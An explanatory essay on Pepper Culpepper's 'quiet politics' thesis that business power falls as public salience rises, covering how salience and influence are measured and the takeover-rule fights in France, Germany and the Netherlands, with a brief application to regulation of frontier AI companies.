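# Quiet politics: how public attention limits business power, and whether it limits AI companies

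## What quiet politics means and what the claim predicts

In political science, quiet politics is rule-making on issues that most voters ignore, where officials, experts and organised interests do nearly all the work. Noisy politics is rule-making on issues that many voters follow, where parties, media and campaigners compete openly. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper popularised both terms with *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), a study of the rules for buying and selling companies in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Culpepper argued that managers of large firms usually get the rules they want while politics is quiet, but lose much of that advantage once it becomes noisy. Other researchers have since applied the idea to Brexit, bank regulation and Danish wage bargaining. The idea is also relevant to frontier AI companies, firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google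 that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, because some AI rules get news coverage while others pass through technical committees that hardly anyone watches.

In the book's last chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper summarises the finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up." In a longer version in the same chapter, he specifies that the *disproportionate* influence of managers' organisations shrinks as the public starts to care. The claim can therefore be true even if firms keep winning after an issue turns noisy, for instance because voters agreed with them all along. Morgan and Ibsen (2021), in *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, describe business on a noisy issue as one actor among many, still rich and powerful but able to lose when politicians have an election to think about.

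Political salience is an issue's "importance to the average voter, relative to other political issues", according to a definition quoted in a review of the book called *Quiet politics*. An issue that a few thousand people care about passionately may therefore have low salience. An issue can also lose salience even if nobody's feelings about it change, because a war or recession has become more important to voters.

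Elsewhere Culpepper defines quiet politics more loosely, as a policy process that organised interest groups dominate and the public cannot see. A blog entry also titled *Quiet politics* reproduces this definition. It is poorly suited to testing the claim, because if domination by interest groups is part of what makes politics quiet, business wins in quiet politics by definition. Defining quiet politics by voters' attention alone avoids this problem because it leaves open who wins.

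The book is about corporate control, meaning who has the power to run a company and the rules by which others can buy that power. In a hostile takeover, a buyer acquires a controlling stake against the wishes of the company's managers. Some countries leave companies open to this, and others give managers ways to block it. The choice matters because takeovers lead to reorganisations and layoffs and can undo bargains between managers and workers. Yet voters seldom pay attention to takeover law, so parties and legislatures mostly leave it to what Culpepper calls managerial organisations, the associations and networks through which managers of large firms act politically. In all four countries, Culpepper reports, these managers got the rules they favoured. They relied mainly on lobbying capacity and deference, the readiness of legislators, officials and reporters to accept managers' expertise.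 Culpepper gives campaign donations little weight.

"Business" in the claim therefore refers to managers. Shareholders are also business people, but Culpepper lists crusading institutional investors among the managers' opponents.

Salience also differs from technical complexity, which is how much specialist knowledge it takes to understand and write the rules. Complex issues tend to have low salience, since voters and journalists struggle to follow disputes over subjects such as accounting standards. But Morgan and Ibsen point out that technical issues can become noisy too, though this is less likely. The overlap makes the claim harder to test, because if business does well on issues that are both obscure and complicated, the cause could be voters' inattention or the expertise that only firms have.

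### Liking an outcome, causing it, and facing no opponent

Business influence is the difference between the policy that emerged and the one that would have emerged had firms done nothing. Nobody observes the second policy, so researchers use substitutes. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) sorts these into three approaches: following a decision step by step (process-tracing), asking who had influence ("attributed" influence), and comparing the outcome with what each group wanted (preference attainment).

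Preference attainment is the easiest measure to apply to hundreds of issues at once, but it captures whether business *liked* the result, not whether business caused it. A government that came to office wanting low corporate taxes will give firms a result they like even if they never lobby. The score also depends on the "reversion point", the policy that would apply if no new law passed. Suppose firms want no levy and the legislature settles on a levy of 4. If a levy of 10 would otherwise have stayed in force, firms gained 6, though that might have happened without their influence. If there was no levy before, they lost 4. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) reports that assessments of lobbying success differ depending on whether researchers account for the reversion point.

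Being the only side present is a separate matter. In 1997 the Dutch Peters Committee set out to write a voluntary code of good practice for companies. A former chief executive chaired it, and the association of companies that issue securities, pension funds and the Amsterdam Stock Exchange were all represented, but unions were not. Dutch companies essentially ignored the committee's forty recommendations, and finance scholars treat it as a textbook failure of self-regulation. Culpepper instead sees the result as consistent with the managers' first priority, which was to keep their defences against takeovers.

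Managers liked the outcome, and organised labour had no seat on the committee. Whether managers caused the outcome depends on what a committee with union members, or a parliament, would have written instead. If nobody outside the committee cared, officials might have settled for a weak code without any pressure. If managers worked to have the matter sent to a friendly committee, then labour's absence was itself a result of their influence. Counting who took part cannot distinguish these two explanations, and neither can comparing the final code with what managers wanted. Culpepper's evidence on this question comes from process-tracing, with many interviews.

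Most of these methods miss structural power, the influence business has because governments depend on its investment. This influence needs no lobbying, so a minister who drops a proposal for fear that factories will close leaves little evidence for researchers.

### Four political arenas

Culpepper distinguishes four arenas by whether salience is high or low and whether the rules at stake are formal or informal. Formal rules are laws and regulations that the state enforces, while informal rules are codes, agreements and conventions that the parties maintain among themselves.

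| | Formal rules | Informal rules |
|---|---|---|
| **High salience** | Partisan contestation (example: immigration law) | Social partner bargaining (example: a pact between unions and employers on industrial policy) |
| **Low salience** | Bureaucratic network negotiation (example: education regulations) | Private interest governance (example: a voluntary code for company boards) |

Ibsen, Ellersgaard and Grau Larsen (2021) arranged the labels this way in *Quiet Politics, Trade Unions, and the Political Elite Network*. They adapted the table for Denmark and supplied the examples of immigration, industrial pacts and education. They also changed one axis to whether a decision takes place inside or outside parliament, because Danish collective agreements are private deals but highly formalised.

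Managers should be strongest in the bottom right corner of the table, where voters pay no attention and firms write the rules themselves. In the bottom left, voters still pay no attention, but managers must deal with officials, who may have expertise and aims of their own. Managers should be weakest in the top left, because parties there compete for votes on the issue.

Ibsen and colleagues argue that in Denmark, the leaders of the metalworkers' union are close to the centre of the same elite networks as the exporters' association, and the two often settle matters together before anyone else notices. Public-sector and construction unions, which have different interests, have less say. If that is right, quiet politics favours well-placed insiders in general, most commonly businesses.

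### How researchers measure salience

Researchers usually measure an issue's salience with a survey question that George Gallup's polls introduced in the 1930s: what is the most important problem facing the country today? People answer in their own words, and the measure is the share who name the issue. *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits*, from WashU, reports that 10,492 people have answered a version of the question since 2023, and that the economy and inflation rank highest in both parties.

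The trouble with asking voters to name the "most important problem" is that their answer depends on how dissatisfied they are with an issue as well as how much they care about it. *On the Salience of Political Issues* (Wlezien, 2003) shows this with a simple model. Each issue has a weight *b* for how much a voter cares about it, and |*S* − *Q*| is the gap between what the voter wants (*S*) and what the voter gets (*Q*). The "most important problem" is the issue for which *b* × |*S* − *Q*| is largest. Suppose a voter's weight on the economy is 0.5 and the gap is 2, which gives 1.0. The same voter's weight on the environment is 0.3 and the gap is 3, which gives 0.9, so the voter answers "the economy". If the economy improves and its gap falls to 1, its score drops to 0.5 and the answer becomes "the environment", although neither the environment nor the voter's concern for it has changed.

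Wlezien found this pattern in American data from 1973 to 2000. People named the economy more often when economic indicators worsened, and foreign affairs more often when dislike of Russia rose. Asking for the most important "issue" instead does not solve this. *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?* (Jennings and Wlezien, 2011) found that the answers were very similar and concluded that a good measure of importance was still missing.

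Other wording changes have large effects. In September 2009, Yeager, Larson and colleagues randomly split a national sample of 906 adults into four groups (*Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, 2011). In the group asked the traditional question about the country, 49% named the economy or unemployment and 1% named global warming or the environment. Another group was asked what would be the most serious problem facing the *world* in the *future* if nobody acted to stop it. In that group, 10% named the economy and 25% named global warming or the environment, the most common answer. In a telephone survey that November, the share naming global warming or the environment was also much higher with the second question (21% against 2%).

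The 1% figure is probably the right measure of climate change's salience in 2009 for Culpepper's claim, because the claim depends on politicians fearing that they will soon lose votes over whatever issue voters rank first. That argument is not conclusive, though, and the measures will differ widely for any issue whose harms lie mostly in the future.

A second approach asks people to rate how important each issue is to them. Ratings let respondents care about several issues at once, but they also let them call everything very important, as Alex Kustov and James Dennison note in an explainer for Good Authority (2024). Worse, the ratings may not reveal much about how people vote. Niemi and Bartels (1985), in *New Measures of Issue Salience*, examined importance questions from American election surveys of 1979 and 1980. They found no sign that, when judging candidates, voters gave more weight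 to the issues they called important.

The third approach is to count news stories. Epstein and Segal (2000), in *Measuring Issue Salience*, proposed it for studying the justices of the US Supreme Court, who cannot be surveyed, and argued that coverage gives a measure other researchers can reproduce. News counts exist for almost any issue and year, even obscure issues that no pollster would ask about. But they are a less direct measure of what the average voter notices, since fifty articles in the business pages may reach only investors. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, adds that news outlets with different audiences now often cover different stories, so the total can be high even when half the public has heard nothing about the issue.

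None of the three deals well with what political scientists call issue publics, small groups who care intensely about one subject. Kustov and Dennison credit such groups with blocking gun control and immigration reforms that polls show most Americans support. Voters may put heavy pressure on politicians over an issue with low average salience. Such an issue is still quiet by Culpepper's definition, and it is unclear from the claim how business should fare on it.

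### What would count for the claim, and what against it

The clearest support would come from the same legislators facing the same question before and after the public begins to care. If the rule moved away from what managers want, differences between issues could not explain the shift. An example from the book that Good Authority reprinted comes close. The Seventeenth Amendment to the US Constitution let voters, instead of state governments, choose senators, and people at the time saw it as a way to limit big business's hold on the Senate. It failed there in 1902 and passed in 1911. In between, *Cosmopolitan*, then a muckraking magazine, ran a series called "The Treason of the Senate". Alexander Dyck and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation rise in the magazine's circulation made a senator 31 percentage points more likely to switch from no to yes. Its readers may have clustered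 in states that were turning against business anyway, so the figure does not completely isolate the effect of attention.

Comparisons across issues can also help test the claim, which predicts that business will win more often on quiet issues than on noisy ones. These comparisons should include only issues where somebody with a stake opposed business. Otherwise, many of the quiet victories might be on issues nobody minded.

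Rival theories imply different patterns. Torben Iversen and David Soskice hold that decisive voters steer economic policy and that business is weak in advanced democracies, in which case firms should have no special advantage on issues that get little public attention. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson hold that concentrated wealth threatens to overwhelm democratic government, so public attention should not do much to limit business power. Culpepper places the claim between these views, arguing that voters can discipline business but can follow only a few issues at a time. Another possibility is that the party in power decides the rules, which should then change with elections regardless of public attention.

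Evidence against the claim could come from issues with either low or high salience. *Policy Design Below the Political Radar* (Simstich 2025) describes a low-salience case in which German officials still restrained business. In setting rules on producers' responsibility for single-use plastics, they used their own expertise to support a different design. Such cases show that low salience is not enough for business to prevail, but they would threaten the claim only if they were common.

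As examples of noisy politics, Morgan and Ibsen mention a Swiss referendum on inheritance tax, which business won by warning about lost investment, and a successful public campaign by German banks to loosen their own capital requirements. How much such victories weaken the claim depends on where voters stood at the start. They are little evidence against it if most voters already agreed with business. But if firms began in the minority and turned opinion around with resources that no opponent could match, they exercised disproportionate influence in full public view, which should become harder if the claim is right.

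Public attention and business defeat could also occur together even if attention had no effect, because firms that are losing or quarrelling with one another may take their case to the public. Culpepper (2021) concedes that divisions within business open up the expert committees where firms otherwise go unchallenged. A fair test would compare issues that drew different levels of attention but on which business was equally united.

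Researchers have to choose the measure of salience before they look at who won, because the same outcome can support the claim under one measure and count against it under another. Brian Tanguay's review of *Billionaire Backlash*, a later book by Culpepper and Taeku Lee on corporate scandals, recounts how Senator Sheldon Whitehouse spent a decade introducing climate bills that failed against fierce lobbying by the oil industry. On the traditional question, climate is at 1%, so business won on a low-salience issue, as Culpepper would predict. If climate is instead at 25%, the issue people named most, the same defeats count against the claim.

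## Why public attention should weaken business

The managers of a large company know more about takeover rules than almost anyone they need to persuade. According to *Quiet politics*, Culpepper sees this knowledge gap as the managers' most basic advantage. They exploit it through four things: lobbying capacity, deference to their expertise, seats on the groups that draft rules, and influence over how the press describes an issue. Each of these should become less useful once politicians expect voters to notice their decisions.

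### Four tools and what attention does to them

Lobbying capacity means having the staff, money and contacts to reach the right official with a proposal that is ready to use. Governments often welcome this help because, as Morgan and Ibsen point out, ministers generally want good conditions for business and need firms to tell them what those are. If voters are watching, the same minister also hears from unions, campaigners and colleagues worried about the next election, and a reputation for favouring business can lead to accusations of corruption. The lobbyists are as capable as before, but accepting their help may now lose the minister votes. Lobbyists seem to prefer to avoid such attention. In *Influence Rather Than Power*, Bell and Hindmoor interviewed corporate professionals in Australia and found that they generally seek quiet dealings.

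A legislator with no time to study takeover law can defer to managers about what a rule would do, and a mistake does the legislator little political harm if voters aren't paying attention. Once voters care, legislators can win credit by mastering the subject. Few people worried about accounting firms' conflicts of interest, for example, until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. After that, managers' usual ways of influencing policy were no longer enough to decide the outcome.

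Deference to managers can also collapse for reasons unrelated to the issue. Culpepper cites the British politician Michael Gove, who said during the Brexit campaign that people had had enough of experts. Under a government that distrusts experts in general, managers may lose influence even over rules that get no public attention, so their loss of influence would not be evidence that public attention matters.

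Seats on drafting groups let managers shape a rule before anyone votes on it. Culpepper's examples include Britain's Cadbury Committee, which wrote a code of good practice for running companies. The Dutch Peters Committee closely resembled it. Members decide which options go into the draft, so they can leave out the ones they fear most. But the seats are valuable only while politicians leave the matter to the group.

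Some indirect evidence suggests that politicians delegate less on issues the public cares about. In *Public Attention and Statutory Delegation of Executive-Branch Policymaking Discretion*, Lavertu examined US laws from 1947 to 1992 that handed decisions to the executive branch. Congress gave the executive less discretion in areas that the public tended to name as the most important problem. However, once Lavertu accounted for an area's long-term salience, its salience when the law passed predicted little or nothing about how much discretion Congress gave. If committees of managers work the same way, they may keep their mandate through a few months of headlines and be weaker mainly on subjects that voters care about year after year.

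The last tool is framing, the choice of which considerations to emphasize in a story. Reporters covering an obscure subject need someone to explain it and supply a good quote, and business people can do both. When readers start to care, reporters have more reason to learn the details and call the other side. But public attention probably weakens framing less than the other tools, because business interests are often well represented in the media whatever the issue.

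### Who joins the fight

The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider made the underlying argument half a century before Culpepper. In *The Semisovereign People* (1960), he argued that the outcome of a conflict depends on how many bystanders join it. The losing side in a private dispute therefore has reason to involve the public, and the winning side has reason to keep the dispute private. On this view, attention can hurt managers even if the public has no particular dislike of business, because managers are already winning and newcomers are more likely to upset that result than to improve it.

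*Bandwagons and Quiet Corners in Regulatory Governance*, by Braun, Albareda and colleagues, tested the first part of this argument on 47 European Union regulations from 2015 and 2016. It identified 2,656 organisations that took part in consultations, with between 1 and 341 on each regulation. More salient regulations attracted more organisations and a wider mix of them. Complexity seemed to affect the number of organisations but not the mix, so a technical subject did not by itself leave business as the only participant. The study did not measure which organisations got what they wanted. It also left out 17 regulations for which the European Commission held no formal consultation, and these may have been the least salient.

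James Q. Wilson, another American political scientist, explained why most bystanders stay out. Suppose a rule costs each of 50 million households £2 a year and passes the money to ten firms. Each firm gains £10 million, enough to pay for a team of lobbyists, while no household has much reason to fight over £2. Wilson called this combination of concentrated benefits and diffuse costs "client politics". He called the reverse "entrepreneurial politics", where a few firms bear the costs and the benefits are spread across the public. Passing a law of this kind usually takes somebody, perhaps a campaigner or an ambitious legislator, to rouse people who individually have little reason to act. Safety rules for frontier AI companies mostly fit this second pattern.

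Economists reached a similar view of client politics. *Contemporary Regulatory Policy* (Eisner, Worsham and Ringquist, 2006) describes George Stigler's theory that industries in effect buy favourable regulation from legislators, because voters who each lose little and know little about it do not hold anyone accountable. Sam Peltzman added that larger transfers of wealth provoke public opposition, which implies that an industry should ask for somewhat less than the amount that would draw public attention.

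Eisner and colleagues object that this theory explains rules on prices and market entry much better than safety and environmental laws, which impose heavy costs on firms to benefit the public. Those laws multiplied after the late 1960s, as people paid more attention to quality-of-life issues. Culpepper's argument can accommodate both kinds of rule because it allows the broad public's influence to vary with how much attention people pay.

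The quiet politics argument also implies that business should regain power when public attention fades. Eisner and colleagues recount Samuel Huntington's history of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated American railways. At first, farmers and other shippers shaped the rates it set. In the early twentieth century they lost political power and the public paid less attention to railway regulation, so the commission turned to the railways for support. In 1920 Congress directed it to enforce *minimum* rates designed to keep railways profitable. This fits the argument, but the shippers' loss of power might have produced the same result even if public attention had not changed.

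Attention can grow quickly because people take cues from one another. Bonardi and Keim (2005), in *Corporate political strategies for widely salient issues*, describe cascades that activists or non-governmental organisations set off. In an information cascade, people conclude that an issue matters because others seem to think so. In a reputation cascade, they go along to protect their standing. Bonardi and Keim also discuss how firms can keep an issue from becoming salient, so business influence partly determines how much attention it gets.

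### Issues that are both complex and salient

In a 1986 article, the political scientist William Gormley sorted regulatory issues by salience and complexity and named four kinds of politics. The table shows who tends to dominate each kind and what Culpepper's argument would predict for firms.

| | Low complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|
| **High salience** | **Hearing room politics.** Politicians, citizens' groups and journalists argue in the open. Firms should be weakest. | **Operating room politics.** Politicians demand action, but senior officials and technical specialists work out what to do. Firms should lose control of whether a rule exists and keep some control of its details. |
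| **Low salience** | **Street-level politics.** Junior officials deal case by case with the firms they inspect. Firms should do fairly well, mainly through lenient enforcement. | **Board room politics.** Firms and specialist officials settle matters among themselves. Firms should be strongest. |

The top right cell matters most for AI. Voters may insist that companies test their models for dangerous abilities, and a legislature may respond with a law requiring "adequate" tests. But the people best able to decide what counts as adequate may work for the companies. Public attention gives legislators a reason to look for advice outside the companies, but not technical knowledge, so it helps only if someone outside can advise them.

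Gormley's *Policy, Politics, and Public Utility Regulation* (1983), a study of American utility regulation, suggests two kinds of advocate who might fill the role: grass-roots advocates, meaning citizens' groups, and "proxy advocates", state officials such as an attorney general or a consumer counsel who argue on consumers' behalf. In theory, citizens' groups would be effective on technically simple issues. Gormley later reported in *Alternative Perspectives on Intergovernmental Relations* that both kinds of advocate had been very active in three-quarters of the states and effective in some areas but not others. Paul Teske's study of telecommunications cases in the 1980s also found a mixed record for proxy advocates. It found no evidence that citizens' groups were effective, though Gormley thought limited data might explain this.

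Government agencies may also have their own experts, as German officials did when they resisted business over single-use plastics. Campaigners can sometimes turn a hard question into a simple one. Cizmar, in *"Easy Issues" in American Politics*, argues that political debate makes issues easy, but that framing has limits. A slogan may be enough to get a law passed, but it will not help much with writing the test procedure.

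### A legislator's arithmetic

Suppose a legislator is deciding whether to side with business on a rule, and business support, in the form of money, endorsements and good news about local jobs, is worth 1.5% of the vote. Suppose also that 10% of the voters who notice the legislator siding with business would switch their votes as a result. If 15% of voters notice, siding with business loses as many votes as it gains (15% × 10% = 1.5%). If more notice, it loses more votes than it gains.

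| Situation | Voters who notice | Of those, would switch | Votes lost | Value of business support | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet issue | 2% | 10% | 0.2% | 1.5% | Side with business |
| Tipping point | 15% | 10% | 1.5% | 1.5% | Either |
| Noisy issue | 40% | 10% | 4.0% | 1.5% | Oppose business |
| Noisy issue, weak feelings | 40% | 3% | 1.2% | 1.5% | Side with business |
| Small but intense group | 3% | 60% | 1.8% | 1.5% | Oppose business |

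Attention alone is therefore not enough. If only 1% of those who notice would switch their votes, the legislator should side with business even if every voter notices. The share who would switch is also a net figure, which subtracts the voters a legislator gains by siding with business from those lost. If most people who notice agree with business, siding with it gains votes, and more attention makes business stronger. The last row shows how an issue public can beat business even when most voters ignore the issue.

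Legislators must also guess how many people will notice an issue by election day. Suppose 2% notice now, but there is a 30% chance of a scandal that would raise the figure to 60%. The expected share is then 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 60% = 19.4%, which is above the tipping point. A cautious legislator would oppose business while the issue was still quiet. This makes the claim harder to test, because fear of future attention can weaken business before polls or news counts change.

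Real legislators do not make this calculation, and those in safe seats may not care about losing 4% of the vote. But the basic expectation is common in research on public opinion. For example, Soroka and Wlezien (2012), in *Adding Issues and Institutions*, expect the relationship between opinion and policy to vary with an issue's salience and a country's institutions.

### Two rival accounts

Torben Iversen and David Soskice argue in *Democracy and Prosperity* that voters discipline business without keeping track of any particular rule. Their strongest argument is that voters can judge governments by results. Educated voters whose incomes depend on advanced industries reward parties with a reputation for managing the economy well. A government that let managers entrench themselves at everyone else's expense would eventually lose votes, even if no voter could name the law responsible. Firms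 also can't easily threaten to leave, because they depend on skilled workforces that are hard to move.

This kind of discipline probably works for policies with large effects on growth, but it seems too blunt for most individual rules. France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands all became rich with different takeover rules, so a voter looking at the economy could hardly tell which rule was harmful. Iversen and Soskice could reply that a rule with such small effects doesn't matter much to voters anyway, but that isn't true of rules against rare disasters, which a government can neglect through years of good economic results.

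Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson, in *Winner-Take-All Politics*, think organised money wins in general. Their best argument is that voters pay attention briefly, around elections or scandals, whereas organised interests work every day, including while rules are drafted and enforced after a law passes. Often these interests only need to block change, because an old rule can lose its force as the economy changes around it. Hacker and Pierson call this "drift", and it doesn't require any politician to cast an unpopular vote. If they are right, business support in the illustration would be worth far more than 1.5%, and firms could also spend money to reduce the share of voters who notice or switch.

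Business sometimes loses even when it is united and well funded, which is a problem for Hacker and Pierson. Culpepper notes that Swiss business was united but still lost national votes on immigration and executive pay. Hacker and Pierson can answer that firms often win back through enforcement what they lost in the vote, so a fair test has to follow a rule for years after it passes.

Culpepper's middle position is that the side with fewer resources can still win if it attracts media coverage and public concern. Since voters can follow only a few issues at a time, attention to one issue can also keep another out of public view. Morgan and Ibsen describe research by Dorothee Bohle and Aidan Regan on Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's government campaigned loudly on culture and immigration after 2010 while multinational companies continued to negotiate with it in private. Many Hungarians resented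 foreign banks after the financial crisis, and the government imposed punishing taxes on the banks, but German carmakers kept their favourable terms. The carmakers also had structural power because the economy depended on their investment, so the lack of public attention may explain only part of their success.

### If business splits, or the public stops sharing its news

The mechanism assumes that managers want roughly the same thing. If they disagree in front of officials, the officials have to choose between experts instead of simply deferring to them. Culpepper cites Mark Mizruchi's finding that American business has become more divided, which Mizruchi attributes partly to the decline of organised labour, the common enemy of businesses. Attention can itself widen such divisions. Scott James found that after the financial crisis, large British banks stopped defending their common interests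 once it was clear that the government would impose structural reforms, and each began to fight over how the reforms would affect its own structure.

When businesses are divided over a policy, public attention may determine only which firms win. A law that one AI company opposes and its competitor supports is therefore weak evidence about the power of business as a whole.

Division also changes who lobbies. *Conflict and salience as drivers of corporate lobbying*, an elite survey experiment, argues that firms are more likely to lobby on their own, rather than through a business association, when conflict is high and salience is low. If so, the managerial organisations at the centre of Culpepper's book may be absent from some of the quiet issues where they should be strongest. Culpepper now agrees that individual companies, especially the technology giants, are displacing associations, and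 says that researchers know little about how this changes business influence.

The other assumption is that voters get broadly the same news. Culpepper calls the media the feedback mechanism of democracy, and argues that it can work even when large corporations own the outlets, because reporters still want the scoop. This feedback works less well if different groups of voters hear about different events. In the illustration, the legislator loses 4% of the vote on a noisy issue because 40% of voters notice and a tenth of them switch. But if all of that 40% follow outlets that the legislator's own supporters ignore, hardly any of them would have voted for the legislator anyway, so the legislator could safely treat the issue as quiet even though a national poll would show it to be noisy.

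## Takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan

Culpepper tested the argument on four countries where managers of large companies had little reason to fear a hostile bid around 1990. The book's opening chapter, *Corporate Control and Political Salience*, describes continental Europe and Japan as having "passive" markets for corporate control, where hostile takeovers hardly ever happened and business and political leaders worked together to prevent them. Britain and the United States had "active" markets, where companies changed hands freely. Over the next two decades, foreign pension funds and hedge funds bought more shares in the passive markets and pressed for higher returns, and many scholars expected national differences to disappear.

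By 2006 French managers had given up most of their protection against takeovers, German and Dutch managers had kept theirs, and Japanese managers had lost one kind and were building another. Since the four countries started in similar positions and faced similar pressure, something that differed between them should explain the outcomes. Culpepper argues that managers in these countries wanted different things. Other scholars point to the party in government, the coalition of interests behind the rules, or the country's legal tradition.

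### How friendly shareholders block a bid

If eleven friendly companies each own 5% of a manufacturer, they hold 55% together, and no bidder can get a majority unless some of them sell. The manufacturer may own shares in them in return, an arrangement known as cross-shareholding. Scholars call money invested this way "patient capital", because the owners keep their shares for years even if someone offers a good price.

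No contract obliges these companies to keep their shares. If two of the eleven sell, the friendly stake falls to 45% and a bidder can win. The other nine then have more reason to sell, because the money they have tied up in shares no longer guarantees protection. Such a network can last for decades and then break up within a few years, even if parliament does nothing.

Managers can also use formal defences, such as a right to issue new shares to an ally when a bidder appears. These depend on company law, so legislators and courts can restrict them.

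Takeover rules matter to workers as well as investors. A study of the 100 largest European corporations, cited in *Who Cares about Financialization?* (Callaghan 2013), found that in 1995 labour received 68% of net value added in British companies and 88.6% in German ones. The two economies differed in many other ways, so takeovers may not explain the whole gap, but the gap gives unions a reason to side with managers against bidders.

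| | Main protection around 1990 | What managers wanted | Who wanted something else | Result by 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **France** | Small stakes held by friendly companies | An open market in which they could buy other firms | Politicians calling for "economic patriotism" | Companies sold the stakes |
| **Germany** | Large blocks of shares and cross-shareholdings | To keep their protection | The European Commission | A national law let managers resist bids |
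| **Netherlands** | Legal defences, such as special shares for allies | To keep their protection | The Liberal Party, the finance ministry and institutional investors | Most defences survived |
| **Japan** | Cross-shareholdings | New defences as the old ones disappeared | Bidders and activist investors | Guidelines and court rulings allowed defences within limits |

### France: managers sold their own protection

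Much of the French network dated from the privatisations of the 1980s, when the government placed blocks of shares with a "hard core" of friendly firms. In 1996 the insurer AXA agreed to buy UAP, another insurer near the centre of the network. The combined company's stakes in the network's non-financial firms were mostly below 5%, so selling them would not have exposed those firms to takeover if all the other companies had kept their stakes. But other companies took AXA's move as a sign that the system was ending, reconsidered the purpose of their own stakes, and sold them too.

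In *The Managerial Origins of Institutional Divergence in France and Germany*, Culpepper attributes the managers' change of mind to a new strategy. During the 1990s many large French firms decided to grow by buying other companies, at home and abroad, and cross-shareholdings tied up money they could have spent on acquisitions. Managers who favoured open markets also took over the main employers' organisations, which then pushed for laws to support takeovers, especially while politicians debated the European Union's takeover directive between 2001 and 2006.

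French politicians often said they wanted to protect French companies from takeovers. In 2005 the prime minister, Dominique de Villepin, called for "economic patriotism", but managers did not return to protecting one another.

This is good evidence that managers' preferences mattered, but weaker evidence that managers influenced the government, because they owned or controlled the shares and could sell them without parliament's permission. The political question is whether the government would have stopped the sales if managers had been weaker. Villepin's speech came years after most companies had sold, so it is weak evidence of what a determined government could have done in 1997.

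French managers also did not get everything they wanted. Ben Clift, a political economist at the University of Warwick, found that France departed from its earlier liberal rules when it wrote the takeover directive into national law. In *Protection of Domestic Bank Ownership in France and Germany*, Goyer and Valdivielso del Real report that both French and German banks could resist unsolicited bids, especially from foreign competitors. The contrast between the two countries is therefore clearer for industrial companies than for banks.

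Hostile takeovers were also rare in both countries. Between 2000 and 2004, bidders completed three worth more than $100 million in France and one in Germany. These numbers are too small to show how open each market was, so the argument that the two countries diverged depends more on what happened to the stakes held by friendly shareholders.

### Germany: managers, unions and both main parties

In 1999 the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, said he was open to hostile takeovers. That November the British mobile phone company Vodafone bid for Mannesmann, a German engineering and telecommunications group. Mannesmann's managers resisted in public for almost three months before agreeing to a deal worth roughly €180 billion. Other German managers could see that even a very large company was vulnerable to a takeover if it lacked a controlling shareholder.

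The next fight was over the European Commission's attempt to harmonise takeover rules, which had begun in the early 1970s (Callaghan and Höpner, *European Integration and the Clash of Capitalisms*, 2005). By 2000 the Commission's proposal included a neutrality rule, which would have stopped a target company's board from fighting a bid without shareholder approval. That June, the Council of Ministers, where national governments vote, endorsed the proposal.

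On 4 July 2001 the European Parliament split 273 to 273 on the takeover directive, with 22 abstentions, and under its rules a tie meant rejection. Klaus-Heiner Lehne, the German Christian Democrat who guided the text through Parliament, had recommended rejecting it. According to Parliament's record of the proposal, *Company law*, his main reason was that a neutrality rule was fair only on a "level playing field", and companies elsewhere would still have defences that German ones lacked. The Independent's *European takeover code sunk by German MEPs* describes a last-minute campaign by German members, who feared that the directive would expose German companies to hostile bids.

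The German government was already preparing its own law, and reports of its reaction to the vote differ. Agence Europe's *Mitigated reactions following rejection of takeover directive by EP* reports that a finance ministry spokesperson said the ministry was "surprised" and promised a bill "in compliance with the European directive". But Dombey and Williamson (2001) reported in the Financial Times that the government welcomed the rejection and that its draft let managers take defensive measures. The law that parliament passed later that year let a management board take such measures if the company's supervisory board agreed.

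German managers liked this result, but it is hard to tell how much they caused it. Dombey (2001) reported that both unions and corporations had pressed German members to vote no. The new law also gave workers a role in defending companies, because employee representatives fill half the seats on the supervisory boards of the largest German firms. Unions might have obtained much the same rule even if managers had not lobbied.

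German politicians also had reasons of their own. Callaghan and Höpner report that companies' stock market value per employee was more than six times higher in Britain than in Germany. Suppose a British company and a German company each employ 10,000 people, but investors value the British one at £6 billion and the German one at £1 billion. The British company could buy the German one by offering its own shares in exchange, but the German company could hardly do the reverse. German politicians could therefore expect, without a lobbyist telling them, that most takeover targets in a common market for companies would be German.

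The directive that finally passed in December 2003 let each country choose whether to require board neutrality. Frits Bolkestein, the commissioner responsible, said it was "not worth the paper it is written on".

### The Netherlands: a code without consequences

Dutch managers relied more on legal defences. A company could place preference shares with a friendly business partner in an emergency, or issue priority shares that carried special rights over board appointments. Dutch law also required large domestic companies to adopt the "structured regime", in which a supervisory board of outsiders chose both the managers and its own new members. A bidder who bought most of the shares therefore could not simply vote the managers out.

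Shareholders had reason to object. In *The Role of Self-Regulation in Corporate Governance* (2001), de Jong, DeJong and colleagues compared Dutch companies by Tobin's Q, roughly a firm's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. They estimated that the legally required structured regime reduced the ratio by 0.60, from 1.89 to 1.29. Companies with takeover defences also had lower values. That may be because weak companies were more likely to adopt defences, but investors who read such figures would still have wanted change.

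The Peters Committee grew out of a 1996 agreement between the association of share-issuing companies and the Amsterdam stock exchange. It made forty recommendations, which Dutch companies largely ignored, and relied on investors to punish companies that did not comply. De Jong and colleagues found that only 159 of 208 firms reported on what they had done, and nothing happened to the rest. One takeover defence became less common, but they found little other effect.

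They contrast this with Britain's similar Cadbury Committee. The London Stock Exchange required companies to explain any failure to follow the Cadbury code, and auditors reviewed their statements. Board structures then changed significantly. A committee dominated by business people can therefore still produce rules that constrain managers. The difference was that nobody with power over Dutch companies, including the finance minister, threatened to act if they ignored the code.

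In late 1997 the finance ministry also proposed a law that would let a court order a company to lift its defences, but only if the bidder had held 70% of the shares for a year, according to Eurofound's *Corporate governance* (1998). A bidder for a company worth €10 billion would have had to spend at least €7 billion and then wait a year before asking for control. Eurofound judged that even this proposal would leave the basic balance of power intact.

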